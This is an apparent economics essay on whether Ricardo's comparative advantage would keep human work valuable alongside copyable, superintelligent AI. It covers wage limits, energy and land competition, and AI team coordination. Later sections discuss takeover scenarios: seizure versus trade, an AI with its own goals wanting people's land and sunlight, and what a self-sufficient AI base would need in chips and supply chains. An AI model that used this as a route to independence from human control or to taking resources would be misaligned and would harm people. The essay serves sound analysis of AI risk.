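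Self-supply can also hurt other customers. With six bicycle makers as customers, the saddle specialist's cost is $9 a saddle. If two of the makers start making their own saddles, the specialist's cost rises to $11.50 and it closes, so the other four have to go back to stitching their own at $10. An AI that was a supplier's largest customer could similarly hurt the supplier's other customers by taking its own work in-house.

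## Comparative advantage: what the theorem proves and assumes

Ricardo described a gain from trade that comes from differences in opportunity cost and exists even when one side is better at everything. It requires neither the shared machine that lets a saddle specialist serve many bicycle makers nor the practice that benefits Smith's nailers. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam once challenged the economist Paul Samuelson to name a proposition in the social sciences that was both true and non-trivial. According to Morales Meoqui (2023), the only answer Samuelson could think of some thirty years later was comparative advantage.

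### Cloth and wine

In *On Foreign Trade*, the seventh chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo supposed that England and Portugal needed these amounts of labor, counted in men working for a year:

| | Cloth | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 |

Portugal needs less labor for both goods. Suppose the two countries swap one unit of cloth for one unit of wine. England uses 100 men to make the cloth and gets wine that would have taken 120 of its own men, so it saves the labor of 20. Portugal uses 80 men to make the wine and gets cloth that would have taken 90, so it saves the labor of 10. Portugal gains by buying cloth from England, even though England is worse at making it, because Portugal's men are more useful in the vineyards.

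Both countries can gain at other prices too. Let p be the number of units of cloth that buy one unit of wine. England uses 100p units of labour to make the cloth it trades for a unit of wine, which would take 120 to make at home, so it gains if p is less than 120/100, or 1.2. Portugal uses 80 units of labour to make a unit of wine and trades it for cloth that would take 90p to make at home, so it gains if p is more than 80/90, or about 0.89. Both gain at any price between these limits, which are the countries' opportunity costs, because making a unit of wine means giving up about 0.89 units of cloth in Portugal and 1.2 in England.

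This derivation treats Ricardo's numbers as constant costs per unit, however much each country makes, which he may not have meant. Bernhofen and Brown (2018), in *On the Genius Behind David Ricardo's 1817 Formulation of Comparative Advantage*, trace that reading to James Mill in 1821 and think Ricardo was counting the labor required to make the quantities the countries actually traded. On their reading, England still saves the labor of 20 men and Portugal that of 10, and as *George Grote's manuscript essay on "Foreign trade"* points out, the argument no longer depends on constant costs. Morales Meoqui goes further and denies that Ricardo was measuring the gains from trade at all. The dispute affects how much credit Ricardo deserves, but not whether the theorem is true.

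The theorem requires the two sides' advantages to differ in degree. John Stuart Mill gives an example in *Of the Laws of Interchange between Nations* (1844). If cloth and corn each take 100 days' labor in Poland and 150 in England, neither country has a reason to trade. If corn takes 200 days in England instead, both countries have a reason to trade. Deardorff (1998), in *Benefits and Costs of Following Comparative Advantage*, calls this a double comparison, across goods as well as countries. A country cannot have a comparative disadvantage in everything, and all the cost ratios are very unlikely to be equal.

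People will have something to sell to an AI only if they can make something it wants. *Comparative advantage and AI* criticizes an online tool that illustrates the theorem with human and AI workers. In the tool's example, the people end up making craft furniture and giving one another therapy. They can sell these to each other, but an AI with no use for them would not buy them.

### Designs and reports

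Suppose an AI can make 1,000 designs or 100 reports in an hour, and a person can make one design or half a report. The AI is 1,000 times as productive at designs and 200 times as productive at reports. The AI gives up 10 designs for each report it writes, while the person gives up only 2, so both gain if the person trades reports to the AI for between 2 and 10 designs each.

If one report trades for 6 designs, the person spends two hours writing a report and gets 6 designs for it. Two hours of designing would have produced only 2. The AI gives up 6 designs for the report, instead of the 10 it could have made in the time it would take to write one itself. Each side gains 4 designs, which would take the person four hours to make and the AI 14.4 seconds.

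The AI will not give more than 10 designs for a report, because it can write one itself in the time it takes to make 10 designs. The person writes half a report an hour, so their hourly income cannot exceed 5 designs, however well they bargain. The AI makes 5 designs in 18 seconds. If it became ten times faster at both tasks, the person's limit would still be 5 designs an hour, but the AI would make them in 1.8 seconds.

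The person can lose much more if the AI improves at reports alone. Suppose it learns to write 500 an hour and still makes 1,000 designs. It then gives up 2 designs for each report, as the person does, so neither gains from trade and the person again gets only one design an hour. Ricardo considered a similar case, in which England finds a better way to make wine and stops importing it. He thought a big enough improvement might even lead the countries to swap products. Likewise, if the AI could write 1,000 reports an hour, it would give up only one design for each, and the person could start trading designs for reports. The person would then get at most one report for an hour's work, and the AI would need 3.6 seconds to write it.

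The person is never worse off than in isolation in any of these cases, but may be much worse off than the year before, which Ricardo's theorem does not rule out.

### What trade is sure to achieve, and when

The theorem proves that each side can do at least as well by trading as in isolation. If their opportunity costs differ, there are prices at which each can have more of one good without having less of the other. A side that gets a worse offer can refuse it and go on producing for itself. This rests on five assumptions:

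- Each side has a fixed amount of labor.
- Labor cannot move from one side to the other.
- Exchange costs little.
- Each side's property is secure.
- A side that refuses to trade is left alone with what it has.

An AI's time is worth saving only if its supply of labor is fixed, which may not be true of an AI that can copy itself. An essay on Econlib about AI and comparative advantage points out that an AI has limited computing power, just as a person has limited time. Computing power spent on the parts of a radiologist's job that need judgment could instead read thousands of other scans.

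Ricardo knew how much his theorem depended on labor and capital staying in their own countries. He wrote that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would be better off if England's capital and labor moved to Portugal to help make both the cloth and the wine there. He thought this did not happen because owners feared for capital they could not supervise and people disliked leaving home. Ruffin, in *David Ricardo's Discovery of Comparative Advantage*, calls this immobility the theorem's key assumption. The assumption is doubtful for an AI and the humans around it, because a power station that supplies a town can supply a data center instead without anyone having to emigrate.

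The last two assumptions exclude seizure, so the theorem leaves open whether seizure would pay more than trade.

Textbook examples also assume only two goods, one kind of labor and no transport costs. Deardorff explains that economists have proved the theorem in much more general models without these simplifications, so the complexity of the real economy is a weak objection. But most of the general proofs still need other assumptions, such as that no trader is large enough to influence prices and that producers bear the full costs of what they do. If trade makes a polluting industry grow, the simple calculation leaves out the cost of the extra pollution.

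Even when a country gains from trade, some of its people may lose. Deardorff cites a theorem by Wolfgang Stolper and Samuelson implying that trade lowers the real income of people who own factors of production that are scarce in their country, such as unskilled workers in the United States. If humanity took the person's place in the example, people who wrote reports would gain from trading with the AI, while people who made designs would face a competitor that makes 1,000 an hour. The winners would gain enough to compensate the losers, but they might not do it.

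### Dividing the gain

When the person writes one more report and the AI writes one fewer, the person makes 2 fewer designs and the AI makes 10 more. Together they have the same number of reports and 8 more designs. The price determines only how they split the 8. At a price of 9 designs per report, for instance, the person gains 7 and the AI gains 1.

Mill asked how countries would divide the gain from trade, which Ricardo had not. In his example, 10 yards of cloth take as much labor to make as 15 yards of linen in England and 20 in Germany. The price of 10 yards of cloth has to settle between 15 and 20 yards of linen, at the point where the linen England wants to buy exactly pays for the cloth Germany wants. If England wants more linen at the going price, it has to offer better terms. In the extreme case where Germany would take no more cloth however cheap it became, England might have to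 keep lowering its price until Germany had practically the whole gain. Mill expected unequal divisions to be much more common than equal ones.

In the AI example, the person does best if many AIs compete for the work of a few people. Each AI would still write some of its own reports, giving up 10 designs for each, so the AIs would bid the price of a report up toward 10 designs. But if there were only one AI and it needed few reports, people would undercut one another until the price was close to 2 designs, and they would earn hardly more than they would without trade. Mill also showed that a country can sometimes take a larger share of the gain by taxing its trade. A single large AI might get a similar result by buying fewer reports to keep the price down.

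The theorem does not show that people could live on their share. *What will remain for people to do* argues that even if machines were better at every task, it would be more efficient to leave people the tasks in which they had a comparative advantage. But *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that an efficient assignment of tasks does not determine what anyone is paid. About a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today, although comparative advantage applies to them too. If food and rent cost the equivalent of 6 designs for every hour worked, the person in the example could not cover them by selling reports at any price the AI would accept.

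A guarantee of doing at least as well as in isolation also protects some people more than others. A farmer with enough land could survive without trading, but a tenant in a city could not, so the theorem gives the tenant no useful minimum. According to a commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI*, the economist Noah Smith expects comparative advantage to preserve human jobs only if AIs do not compete with people for the same scarce resources. AIs could legally bid up the price of land, which would let the farmer sell at a profit but raise the tenant's rent.

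### Ants and the cost of dealing with people

Mill noted that the cost of carrying goods between countries comes out of the gains from trade. So does the cost of finding a partner, explaining what one wants and checking the result. In the AI example, each report creates a gain of 8 designs, so trade is worthwhile only if these costs total less than that, or 28.8 seconds of the AI's time. Such costs can also change what is worth trading. *Local comparative advantage* (Deardorff, 2014) restates the law to account for them, because production costs alone may not predict who sells what.

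People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks they misidentify the reason, which is that humans and ants can't communicate. Ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as clearing buildup from pipes, carrying glue to a crack inside a wall, or staying out of kitchens. People can't get most of this by force, since killing the ants doesn't clear the pipe. But they also can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay them, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a bargain it made five minutes ago.

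An AI can talk to people, so this obstacle would not apply. People also would not need to understand most of the AI's thinking. Grace points out that "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a valuable bargain with ants, and it requires only very simple ideas. She accepts that an AI may eventually do everything people can, whereas ants can still do things that humans can't. But she sees no reason why AI must reach that point at the same time as it becomes very powerful.

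*Comparative advantage and AI* replies that language would not be enough. A talking ant still could not find out whether China was building new submarines, because it would not know what a submarine was. Humans also cannot build reliable robots as small as ants, while a superintelligence could build machines to replace human workers. The submarine example is a fair objection to using ants as spies, but it does not rule out a deal in which they leave the kitchen. Commenters on the essay mention dogs and honeybees, which have long worked with people despite understanding far less than a human employee does. One commenter adds that people tend to care about honeybees' well-being only as far as it is useful.

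Some AIs already hire people. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a site with more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An AI agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. This supports Grace's point about communication, but it is weaker evidence for Ricardo's, because the agent could not carry beer at all. Ricardo's theorem matters most when the AI could do the job better itself and still chooses to pay a person to do it.

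A very fast AI might find people too slow to be worth trading with, even if it could talk to them perfectly well. Suppose ordering and checking each report takes 10 seconds of the AI's time. At 1,000 designs an hour, the AI gives up 2.8 designs to do this, which leaves 5.2 of the 8 to share. If the AI becomes ten times faster at both designs and reports, but dealing with a person still takes 10 seconds, it gives up about 28 designs. There is then no gain left to share, even though the person's comparative advantage in reports is as large as before.

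This assumes that the AI gets no faster at dealing with people and can do nothing else while it waits, and neither is certain. An AI could send its instructions and return to its designs. It would then give up only the computing power it used to write the order and check the work, and that amount might fall as it improved. Waiting matters more when other work depends on the result. If an AI needs a report halfway through a project, it could write the report in 36 seconds, while waiting for a person to write it would hold up the project for two hours. But an AI can order zinc months ahead and keep a stock. Slowness is therefore a greater threat to people who sell quick intellectual work than to people who sell goods that can be stored.

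## Human labor when AI workers can be copied

In the example of designs and reports, the AI bought reports because its hours were limited. Suppose instead that anyone can run another copy of it for $2 an hour, including chips and electricity. Each copy can write 100 reports an hour, so a report costs 2 cents. No buyer will pay the person more than that for a report. The person writes half a report an hour, so they earn at most 1 cent an hour.

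The person still has a comparative advantage in reports, and would earn only 0.2 cents an hour by making designs. But an hour of their work saves the AI only 18 seconds, so their pay cannot exceed the price of 18 seconds of AI time.

| Price of an hour of AI time | Most the person can earn in an hour |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | $50 |
| $200 | $1 |
| $2 | 1 cent |

The first row could apply if there were only a few AIs and designs sold for $10 each. Once another copy costs $2 an hour, owners have a reason to keep adding copies until a design sells for about 0.2 cents. Copying therefore lowers the person's maximum pay from $50 to 1 cent, even though the AI is no better at its work.

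Whether anyone could live on 1 cent an hour depends on what else gets cheaper. A worker would need 300 hours to earn a loaf of bread if it still costs $3, but only one hour if copies of the AI also run the farms and bakeries and the price falls to 1 cent.

### Horses and sunlight

Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that Ricardo's law did not save horses from the glue factory when cars arrived. The law assumes that everyone's labor continues to exist, but a horse's work may be worth less than the hay it needs to live. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, the number of horses has fallen by 40 percent worldwide since 1890, and by 90 percent in Europe.

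Yudkowsky's second example is the sunlight that reaches Earth. He doubts that people could use this light to make more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could make with it. He compares offering human work in exchange for the light to trying to sell Bernard Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Even if the cookie were worth $77 to Arnault, he would not pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere.

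These examples support two claims. One is that wages can fall below what a person needs to live, and the other is that the land, energy and light people live on may be worth more in some other use. Either can be true without the other. If machines did all the paid work but had no use for farmland, people could still grow their own food there. And people with good wages might be living on land that a superintelligence would rather cover with solar panels.

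Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, points out that food for horses became cheaper over time. But city land for stables and people's time to look after the animals became scarce, and both were worth more in other uses once there were motor vehicles.

Horses also had no land of their own. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses never chose to trade with their owners and could not opt out, so Ricardo's theorem did not apply to them. *AGI will not make labor worthless* adds that horses could not use the engines that replaced them, whereas people can use and own machines. These are good reasons to doubt that people must be displaced as horses were, but they depend on people having property.

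The sunlight argument applies only to an AI that can collect most of the Sun's energy and wants more. Keeping people alive would take very little of that energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone together needs about 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the light reaching Earth. An AI that cared about people even a little could easily spare that much, but one that cared only about its own goal would want something at least as valuable in return.

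### Whether computing power stays scarce

Noah Smith replies that computing power will always be limited and that people can work without it. In his example, an AI would produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour medical appointment, but the same computing power would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour. The human should still see the patient, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

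This works as long as there is more $2,000 engineering to do. If owners keep adding computing power, they will eventually run out of such work and start using AIs as doctors. Suppose the computing power for an appointment then costs $2. The patient gains $998 from seeing the AI, but only $200 from seeing the human doctor, even if the doctor charges nothing.

Noah Smith answers that computing power will not become so cheap, because a richer society will find more valuable uses for it. He is right that its opportunity cost can't reach zero while supply is limited. But that opportunity cost depends on the least valuable work that AIs are still doing, not the most valuable. As long as even that work earns more than new chips cost, someone can profit by building more chips.

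He also suggests that people with incomes of $10 million a year would happily pay $300 for a haircut. They might, but if a robot could cut hair just as well for a few cents, the barber could charge $300 only to customers who wanted a human barber.

His best evidence for lasting scarcity is Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. But computing power has kept growing despite the rising cost. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates that the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and about another thousandfold since. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, expect computing power to earn very high returns at first, then about the same returns as other capital after an adjustment that may take a long time. A chip shortage could therefore protect wages for years, but high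 chip prices would also pay for the added supply needed to end it.

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who built the online tool in which people end up making craft furniture, also expects human work to keep its value for some time. In an essay quoted in *And once they take our jobs*, he argues that people keep a comparative advantage as long as a human and an AI together do even slightly better than the AI alone. He expects this to last at least until people only get in the way, computing power is highly abundant, bottlenecks have disappeared and nobody wants anything from humans. He has since said he means 10 to 20 years.

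Wages could fall long before all four conditions hold. In the reports example, abundant computing power alone reduces the person's pay to 1 cent. A slight improvement also justifies only slight pay. *And once they take our jobs* points out that involving slow humans has drawbacks too. Krier has acknowledged that comparative advantage does not by itself ensure that people do well.

### When people and AIs need the same resources

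Noah Smith makes an exception for energy, which people need as much as AIs do. He accepts that if energy is all it takes to make more computing power, AI owners could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food.

Suppose each copy of the AI uses one kilowatt of electricity. It uses 5 watt-hours in the 18 seconds it needs to do an hour of the person's work. If electricity is the AI's only cost, the person's hourly pay can't buy more than 5 watt-hours, however expensive electricity becomes. Their body uses 100 watts day and night, so if they work eight hours a day, they need 300 watt-hours for each hour worked to stay alive. But if chips account for 99 percent of the cost of AI time and electricity for 1 percent, the person's hourly pay can buy up to 500 watt-hours.

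Whether people can live on their wages therefore depends on the price of AI time relative to the price of food and energy. Expensive chips raise the maximum people can earn but not the price of food, while expensive energy raises both, so people may be no better off. The AI's speed also matters, because if it took ten times as long to write a report, the person's work would be worth ten times as much AI time.

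When Noah Smith republished his essay in 2026, he added a preface that narrowed its claim. He now says the main economic danger is AI taking too much land and energy, and he calls for some legal limit on data centers. With such a limit, people could still earn a living even if chips became cheap, but their protection would depend on governments keeping the limit in place.

### What the formal models assume

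Restrepo reaches the same wage limit in a model of a whole economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all human work with enough computing power. He assumes that computing power grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of it or its price rises without limit. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow without more of it.

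In this model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, even the kinds that Ricardo's theorem might seem to leave entirely to people, because people can do only a fixed amount. If people wrote all the reports, for example, and a growing economy needed more and more of them, the shortage would hold back everything else. The AI therefore writes reports too, and its cost of writing them sets the price.

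Restrepo's formula for the wage of people who still do bottleneck work is

W = A × CEU

where CEU, short for compute-equivalent units, is the computing power needed to do the person's work, and A is the output gained from one more unit of computing power. People earn most by doing whatever would take the AI the most computing power. In the example, an hour of designing saves the AI 3.6 seconds and an hour of report writing saves 18, so the person writes reports. People in supplementary work earn less than the formula gives for their skills, because otherwise it would pay to automate their jobs. Wages stop rising while output keeps growing, so the share of income that goes to workers falls toward zero.

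Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small group of typical workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, this move could not raise total output, so the workers must already have been producing at least that much outside the zone, and competition would set their wages at least that high.

The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land, it would have to compete with the AI economy for that land, and wages might fall. Restrepo argues that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, but that would help landowners and not tenants.

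Korinek and Suh study how wages change as automation spreads. They rank tasks by the computing power each requires and assume that machines can do harder tasks over time. At first, automation raises wages because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. Eventually, there are more people than the remaining tasks need, so some have to do work that machines can also do, and wages fall to the price of machine work. In one example with ten units of capital for each unit of labor, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 percent.

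If some tasks are always too hard for machines, wages can keep rising as long as people build up capital fast enough. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages keep rising if the share of tasks only people can do shrinks by less than 18 percent a year. If machines can eventually do everything, wages fall to the return on capital no matter how much people save.

The outlook for wages is worse if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, minerals or sunlight. Each added machine then earns a lower return, so people stop building up capital while automation continues. Wages eventually fall to the return on capital, even if some tasks are always too hard for machines. In a simulation where the fixed resource receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years, whereas they keep rising if production doesn't need the resource. This supports Yudkowsky's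 concern about resources without assuming that anyone steals them.

Two models give better prospects for wages while AI is still an imperfect substitute for people. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises wages unless the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms can replace workers with AI, is above about 3. When a copy can do exactly the same work as a person, this elasticity is infinite. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would now raise average wages but lower workers' share of income. In the United States, that share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. Korinek and Suh also find that wages can rise before they collapse, so higher wages today would not show that human work will keep its value.

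Workers might also move into new jobs. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), once AI is cheaper than the workers it can replace, those workers all move into building AI, and their pay depends on what they contribute to it. The move would not help them for long if copies of the AI could build AI too.

### Income from property and human-made goods

People who own chips, land or shares in AI companies could live well even if their work were worth almost nothing. Restrepo expects nearly all income to go to the owners of computing power, and suggests either taxing that income to fund payments to everyone or treating computing power as a public resource. Without such a policy, people who own none of these assets would still depend on wages. Noah Smith worries that AIs might come to own the computing power. *And once they take our jobs* criticizes Krier for assuming, without explaining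 why, that people would remain the beneficiaries of an economy run by superintelligent AIs.

Some customers will pay more for a human. Korinek and Suh show that if society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as priest and judge, wages could keep growing even when machines could do everything. Restrepo doubts the preference is so strong in medicine. He asks whether parents would refuse their sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked "the human touch". *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than they once kept for work.

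People may also have work checking what AIs produce. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect pay for any work that can be measured to fall toward the cost of computing power, while human checking stays scarce because it takes people's time. But they also expect that fewer people will be able to do this checking, because automation removes the junior jobs in which people become experts.

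Human priests and therapists need customers who want a human and can afford one, and human checkers need customers who do not trust one AI to check another. An AI pursuing its own goals might have no preference for human work and might trust its own copies to check one another. It would then buy from people only when that cost less than running another copy.

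## Division of labor among copies of one AI

An AI that trusted its copies to check one another could also give each copy one job, such as mining ore, smelting it or designing machines. It might then get the benefits of specialization without buying from anyone. These would include the gains Smith described, which do not require workers to start out different. Ricardo's gains require workers to have different opportunity costs, so dividing work among exact copies would not produce them.

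Two copies of the AI that makes 1,000 designs or 100 reports an hour gain nothing if one writes an extra report on the other's behalf, because the first makes 10 fewer designs and the second makes 10 more. But suppose a copy has to spend six minutes reading background material before it starts on designs, and another six before it starts on reports. If both copies do both jobs, each has 48 minutes of the hour left for work, and together they can make 800 designs and 80 reports. If one makes only designs and the other writes only reports, they make 900 designs and 90 reports.

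Copying also removes one of the main reasons people specialize, which is to save training time. In the chair example, five specialists needed only 20 years of training between them. An AI that learned no faster could match that total without specializing, because one copy could learn all five tasks and the rest could copy what it had learned. Copies can still save time by not switching between jobs, work on several parts of a project at once, and use specialized machines if there is enough work for them. But an AI would lose less than a person by not specializing, which weakens the first premise of the economic reply.

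### Hanson and Yudkowsky on self-sufficiency

In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people who think about future technology expect far too much self-sufficiency. Until a few centuries ago, small tribes supplied nearly all their own needs, and he suspects that people still picture the future that way. But modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labor, whose benefits far outweigh the cost of shipping parts and materials between continents. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small connected ones, which Hanson expected to stay far ahead.

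One of Hanson's examples was the "genie" factory, which could make almost any product, including another factory, from a design and a few raw chemicals. He put manufacturing at about 15 percent of GDP and the physical capital for it at about 5 percent. Placing individual atoms promised only to make that capital cheap. To save most of the remaining cost of manufacturing, someone would also have to automate quality control, waste management and error recovery, and fit it all into one device.

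Another example was a "local singularity", in which a small group improves its technology so fast that it outgrows everyone else and takes over. The group would need a very powerful technology that could keep advancing without help from other fields. Hanson thought the world had not yet seen one. He added that among isolated regions, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

Yudkowsky replied in 2008, in an exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He agreed that a team writing better software would still have to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a utility. But he saw this as a reason for the team to make more things itself, because it can't improve what it buys. If a project spends half its budget on programming and half on chips, even free programming would only halve its costs. If it also made the chips, it could cut the other half too, and better chips could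 then speed up its programming.

Hanson answered that automation does not have to lead to local production, because different groups could each automate one part of manufacturing and send one another the results. Yudkowsky pointed out that ordinary computers do most of their own calculations, even though specialized hardware elsewhere could do some of them much faster and sending data costs almost nothing. He admitted that this proved nothing. Computing has since become less local, as people now send questions to AI models that run on specialized chips in distant data centers.

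Hanson's forecast about software has been less accurate. He doubted that anyone would soon put broad, humanlike common sense into a single program, and expected software to become smarter as a collection of narrower programs. A single AI model can now hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems. But it still runs on chips that many companies helped to make, so it is not self-sufficient despite its broad abilities.

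A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the exchange took place, thought that isolated groups were the wrong thing to worry about. A company such as Google can use what the rest of the world makes while keeping its own best tools private. An AI could do the same and get much of the advantage Yudkowsky described without giving up the suppliers Hanson thought it needed.

### What a self-sufficient base would need

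Yudkowsky stressed that self-sufficiency comes in degrees. Machines might make 90 or 99 percent of their own parts and still need one last expensive computer chip. Suppose an AI has 10,000 robots that can make everything they need except chips. If each robot uses one chip and a chip lasts five years, the AI needs 2,000 chips a year to keep them all running. A stock of 10,000 spares would last five years. If the AI instead used the spares to double the number of robots, it would need 4,000 chips a year and have none left.

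To make its own chips, the base would need a chip plant and the machines, pure chemicals and steady electricity to run it. In recent years, the machines that print the finest circuits have come from one Dutch company, ASML, which buys their mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. The AI would have to make such machines, and the tools to build them, or find another method. Yudkowsky thought that a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not let its owner take over the world, because the computing industry relies on a supply chain of chip factories.

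The AI could settle for older kinds of chips, which are easier to make. But they do less computing with the same electricity, and rivals could still buy the best ones. Hanson's comparison between isolated and connected groups applies here too, and it favors the rivals unless the AI has some other large advantage.

The base would also need engineers. Yudkowsky expected design and debugging to stay difficult even after someone had solved manufacturing, and noted that software already takes millions of programmers worldwide. Copies of an AI could do this work, and the AI could make more of them whenever it had spare computers. It could not copy a furnace or a mirror factory this way. Copying therefore helps most with the thinking in the supply chain, and a new base would probably have to buy many of its physical inputs for a long time.

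### Competence and coordination

Even with all the equipment it needed, an AI would have to get its copies to work well together. People find this hard in large groups, which is one answer to the economist Ronald Coase's question of why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) ask how AI might change the answer. Their model separates *competence* (skill at the tasks themselves) from *coordination* (the ability to work with others).

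In the main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores, which is low if either score is low, so a firm of coders has a competence of only 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5. Copies of one AI cannot gain this way, because a thousand copies have the same average scores as one. The gain requires workers who already differ, like the countries in Ricardo's theory of trade.

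Output per worker in a firm of m workers is

L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y* ÷ (1+m)

where y* is the workers' average coordination and φ, set at 7/4, is the strength of the gains from dividing work. The e term rises quickly in small firms and then levels off, because the first few divisions of the work help most. The next term is what workers gain by building on one another's output, and the division by 1+m reflects attention spread over more colleagues.

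As in Becker and Murphy's model, growth eventually stops paying. Setting the slope of the logarithm of output per worker to zero gives φ/(1+m)² = (1−y*)/(1+m), so the best size is

m = φ/(1−y*) − 1

With y* at 3/4, this is 1.75/0.25 − 1, or six workers. It would be between 16 and 17 workers at a coordination of 0.9, and 174 at 0.99. Competence does not appear in the formula, so an AI that became twice as good at every task would produce twice as much per copy, but its best team would be the same size.

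If coordination is above 1, the formula no longer applies, because output per worker keeps rising no matter how large the firm gets. The table uses the model's equation for AI copies with a competence of 5.

| Copies in the firm | Output per copy, coordination 0.75 | Output per copy, coordination 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 13.8 | 24.7 |
| 12 | 13.2 | 28.6 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 35.6 |
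| 10,000 | 2.9 | 45.6 |

Copies might pass this threshold. People have limited attention, struggle to put much of what they know into words, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of a model process information in the same way and can pass one another their complete working notes. Imas and colleagues also assume that copies can share one objective. Yudkowsky expected AIs from different projects to find trade harder because their minds would be built so differently, so an AI might work better with its copies than with another AI.

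### One giant firm and some human specialists

Imas and colleagues then suppose AIs sell to two markets. The deep market buys any quantity at the same price. In the niche market, the price falls as sales rise and reaches zero at 200 units. Once coordination passes 1, a single giant AI firm takes over the deep market, because splitting the firm in two would raise the cost of each unit. The niche market is too small for a giant firm to be useful.

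Suppose the AI scores just over 9 at both tasks, slightly better than any human, and has a coordination of 1.05. Running one copy costs 1. In the main example, people can get 0.25 without working for a firm, so they will work for any wage above that.

| Producer | Units made | Cost per 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Six human specialists, each paid 0.25 | 83 | 1.8 |
| About five AI copies | 200 | 2.4 |
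| 10,000 AI copies | About 820,000 | 1.2 |

The giant firm is the cheapest producer, but it makes thousands of times more than the niche market will buy. A small AI firm could supply that market, but the human team costs less, so the specialists keep their jobs. The human coordinators, who are poor at both tasks but good at helping others work together, lose their jobs.

With these numbers, the specialists undercut the small AI firm only if they will work for less than about a third of what a copy costs. In another of the paper's examples, people can get 1 without working for a firm, which is also the cost of a copy. When AI coordination rises to about 0.85, the firms that employ only people all close at once, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs. This is the same wage limit as in the discussion of copied workers, except that it now also depends on the size of the market.

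Imas and colleagues restrict their result on human specialists to AI near the threshold of superintelligence and do not consider what happens to human jobs if AI keeps improving. They also expect regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to keep a real firm from growing without limit.

Even a giant firm in this model depends on trade, because it makes one product, rents its computers and sells to customers. Better coordination gives an AI a reason to run a very large business, but it doesn't settle whether that business should also produce its own inputs, such as copper. The model cannot show what an AI with its own goals would do, because anyone in it can rent copies at the same price.

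### How well teams of AI agents work

Early tests of AI teams found many problems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven systems in which several agents, each running on a language model, work together. The researchers identified 14 kinds of failure by closely reading 150 records of such work, and later applied the list to more than 1,600. Some failures came from unclear roles or instructions, some from agents misunderstanding one another, and others from poor checking of the results. The systems failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks. These rates alone do not show that teamwork was at fault, because a single agent might have failed on many of the same tasks. But the researchers also noted that teams often did hardly better than single agents on standard tests.

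Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) make a fairer comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave single agents and four kinds of team the same tools, instructions and computing budget, and ran 260 combinations of model, team and test. The six tests included web browsing, software engineering and planning in a game. On financial analysis, which agents can split into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. On the planning test, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. These changes are relative, so a single-agent score of 30 percent would become about 54 percent with the largest gain and 9 percent with the largest loss.

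Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of a task correctly, because there was less left to gain and coordination still used part of the budget. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked them. The statistical model behind these findings explains little more than a third of the variation in performance, so the 45 percent figure is a rough guide, and better AI models may have changed it since.

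An AI with plenty of computing power might accept some waste to finish sooner. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that the philosopher Toby Ord found that four agents needed about twice as many tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) as one agent to do equally well. But they could finish in half the time, because each processed half as many tokens as the single agent. Using ten times as many agents improved performance only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. At that rate, matching one agent with ten times the tokens would take roughly 30 to 120 agents. On Imas and colleagues' measure, coordination is therefore between 0.48 and 0.68, well below 1, though they note that the estimate leaves out the value of speed.

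*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building applications each used the fewest tokens when they worked in teams of about eight. This is close to the six or seven workers in the Imas, Koh and Legg example, but the match means little because tokens per agent don't measure output per agent, and the economists chose their formula to illustrate an idea.

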